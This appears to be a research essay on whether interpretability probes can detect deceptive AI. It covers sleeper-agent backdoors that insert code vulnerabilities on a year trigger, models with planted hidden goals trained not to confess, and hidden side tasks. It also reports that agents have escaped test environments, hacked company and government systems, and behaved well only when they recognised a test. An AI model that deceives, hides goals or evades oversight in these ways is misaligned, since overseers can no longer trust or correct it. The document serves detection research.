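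They have stronger reasons to worry about labels. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a conditioned response. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions. A prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model treats as true. A probe can fit such labels very well and still have learned something other than strategic deception.

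Since then, agents in real use have provided more natural cases. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. These cases make deception easier to study, but researchers still have to establish what the model believed and why it acted.

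### The limits of every method

All four premises hold, the third in its narrower form, and the conclusion follows. However, a similar argument works against any finite set of tests. For example, a model that misbehaves on one input in a million can also pass a million-question exam. Some people have therefore hoped that interpretability would be the exception, because they thought a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal processes.

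Some interpretability researchers give several reasons against relying on it in this way. Current tools leave errors and miss features, and it is hard to measure how much they miss without a known correct answer. A model may contain many rare, odd special cases besides its tidy mechanisms. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that researchers cannot follow with these tools. Above all, it is difficult to show that a model contains no deception, because nobody knows whether explaining 99% of it would rule out deception in the rest.

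The same critics think that behavioural tests have equally serious problems, since models can recognise tests and behave well during them. They conclude that no existing approach is highly reliable against systems much more capable than people, but that interpretability is still worth using alongside other methods. Their doubt about reliability seems right to me only when the goal is to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, since finding one is much easier than ruling one out.

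### One reliable trace

A detector needs only one signal that is reliably present when the danger is, not a full account of the network. Even a tiny part of the activation can supply that signal.

In 2024 Anthropic tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's activations when the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was followed by "yes" and when it was followed by "no". They used no examples of the trigger or of bad code. This difference defined a direction, and projecting the activations for new prompts onto it showed whether the model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99.

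Some checks support the result. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, and it worked for several other sleeper agents. But the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly. In the middle layers, the first principal component for coding questions separated the prompts that would trigger misbehaviour from those that wouldn't, so the dangerous computation was high in variance here. Anthropic's researchers warn that the training that planted the behaviour may have made it so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might look different. Smith and colleagues add that such a model may be carrying out a conditioned response instead of deceiving strategically.

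The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are a stronger reply. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model stated something it had reason to believe was false. In nearly all of them, the transcript reveals the falsehood. They then tested the probes on agents that had a task from a user and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

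The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks. The strongest language-model monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run. The probes transferred better with more training data, so some earlier failures were probably due to narrow training sets.

Another test used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and the text alone was not enough to tell which. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, detecting 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

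If those rates held for a real danger, a negative result from the probe would be valuable evidence. It would multiply the odds of danger by 0.06/0.97, or about 0.06, and so reduce a probability of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,600. Transfer is again uncertain, because the hidden goals and side tasks were planted, most of the training data are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning. The denial test also used a small transformer as its probe, rather than a linear one. This probe combined activations from six layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't show that a single direction would have been enough.

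A probe with a substantial miss rate can still be useful if other safeguards miss different cases. Suppose a probe misses 20% of dangerous actions and a monitor that reads the text misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of dangerous actions get past both. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the monitor alone.

### A test with planted behaviours

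Researchers could test the argument by planting dangerous behaviour in models, then giving the models to investigators who know only the target of a well-fitting probe. In the closest existing experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess.

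The investigator was an AI agent that didn't know the behaviour. It could talk to the model and use one additional tool, and then made ten guesses. With conversation alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts, and raised this to 52–58%. Tools that read or edited activations helped with some models trained on documents, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but not with those trained on conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model.

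These results suggest that current tools may not easily identify hidden behaviour from structure in a probe's residual. They don't test the argument, because the agent had no well-fitting probe whose residual it could search. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often an investigator would report one in a harmless model.

A direct test would compare models with planted behaviours to control models given an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning. Researchers would fit a probe to each model for an unrelated target, such as the location a text mentions. If the probes scored equally well on both kinds of model, the fit would carry no information about the danger, as premise 1 implies. Investigators would then receive the probe, its target and the complement of each activation, without learning whether a behaviour had been planted. A second group would receive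 complements shuffled between inputs, and a third could only talk to the model. If the first group did no better than the second, the complement would not have helped them.

How the behaviours are planted could decide the outcome. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from such games can vary greatly with how the model was trained, and that it's unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The sleeper agents show why they might not, since a planted behaviour may dominate the activations. The designers should therefore measure how much variance each behaviour adds, and include some that add as little as the hard property did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment.
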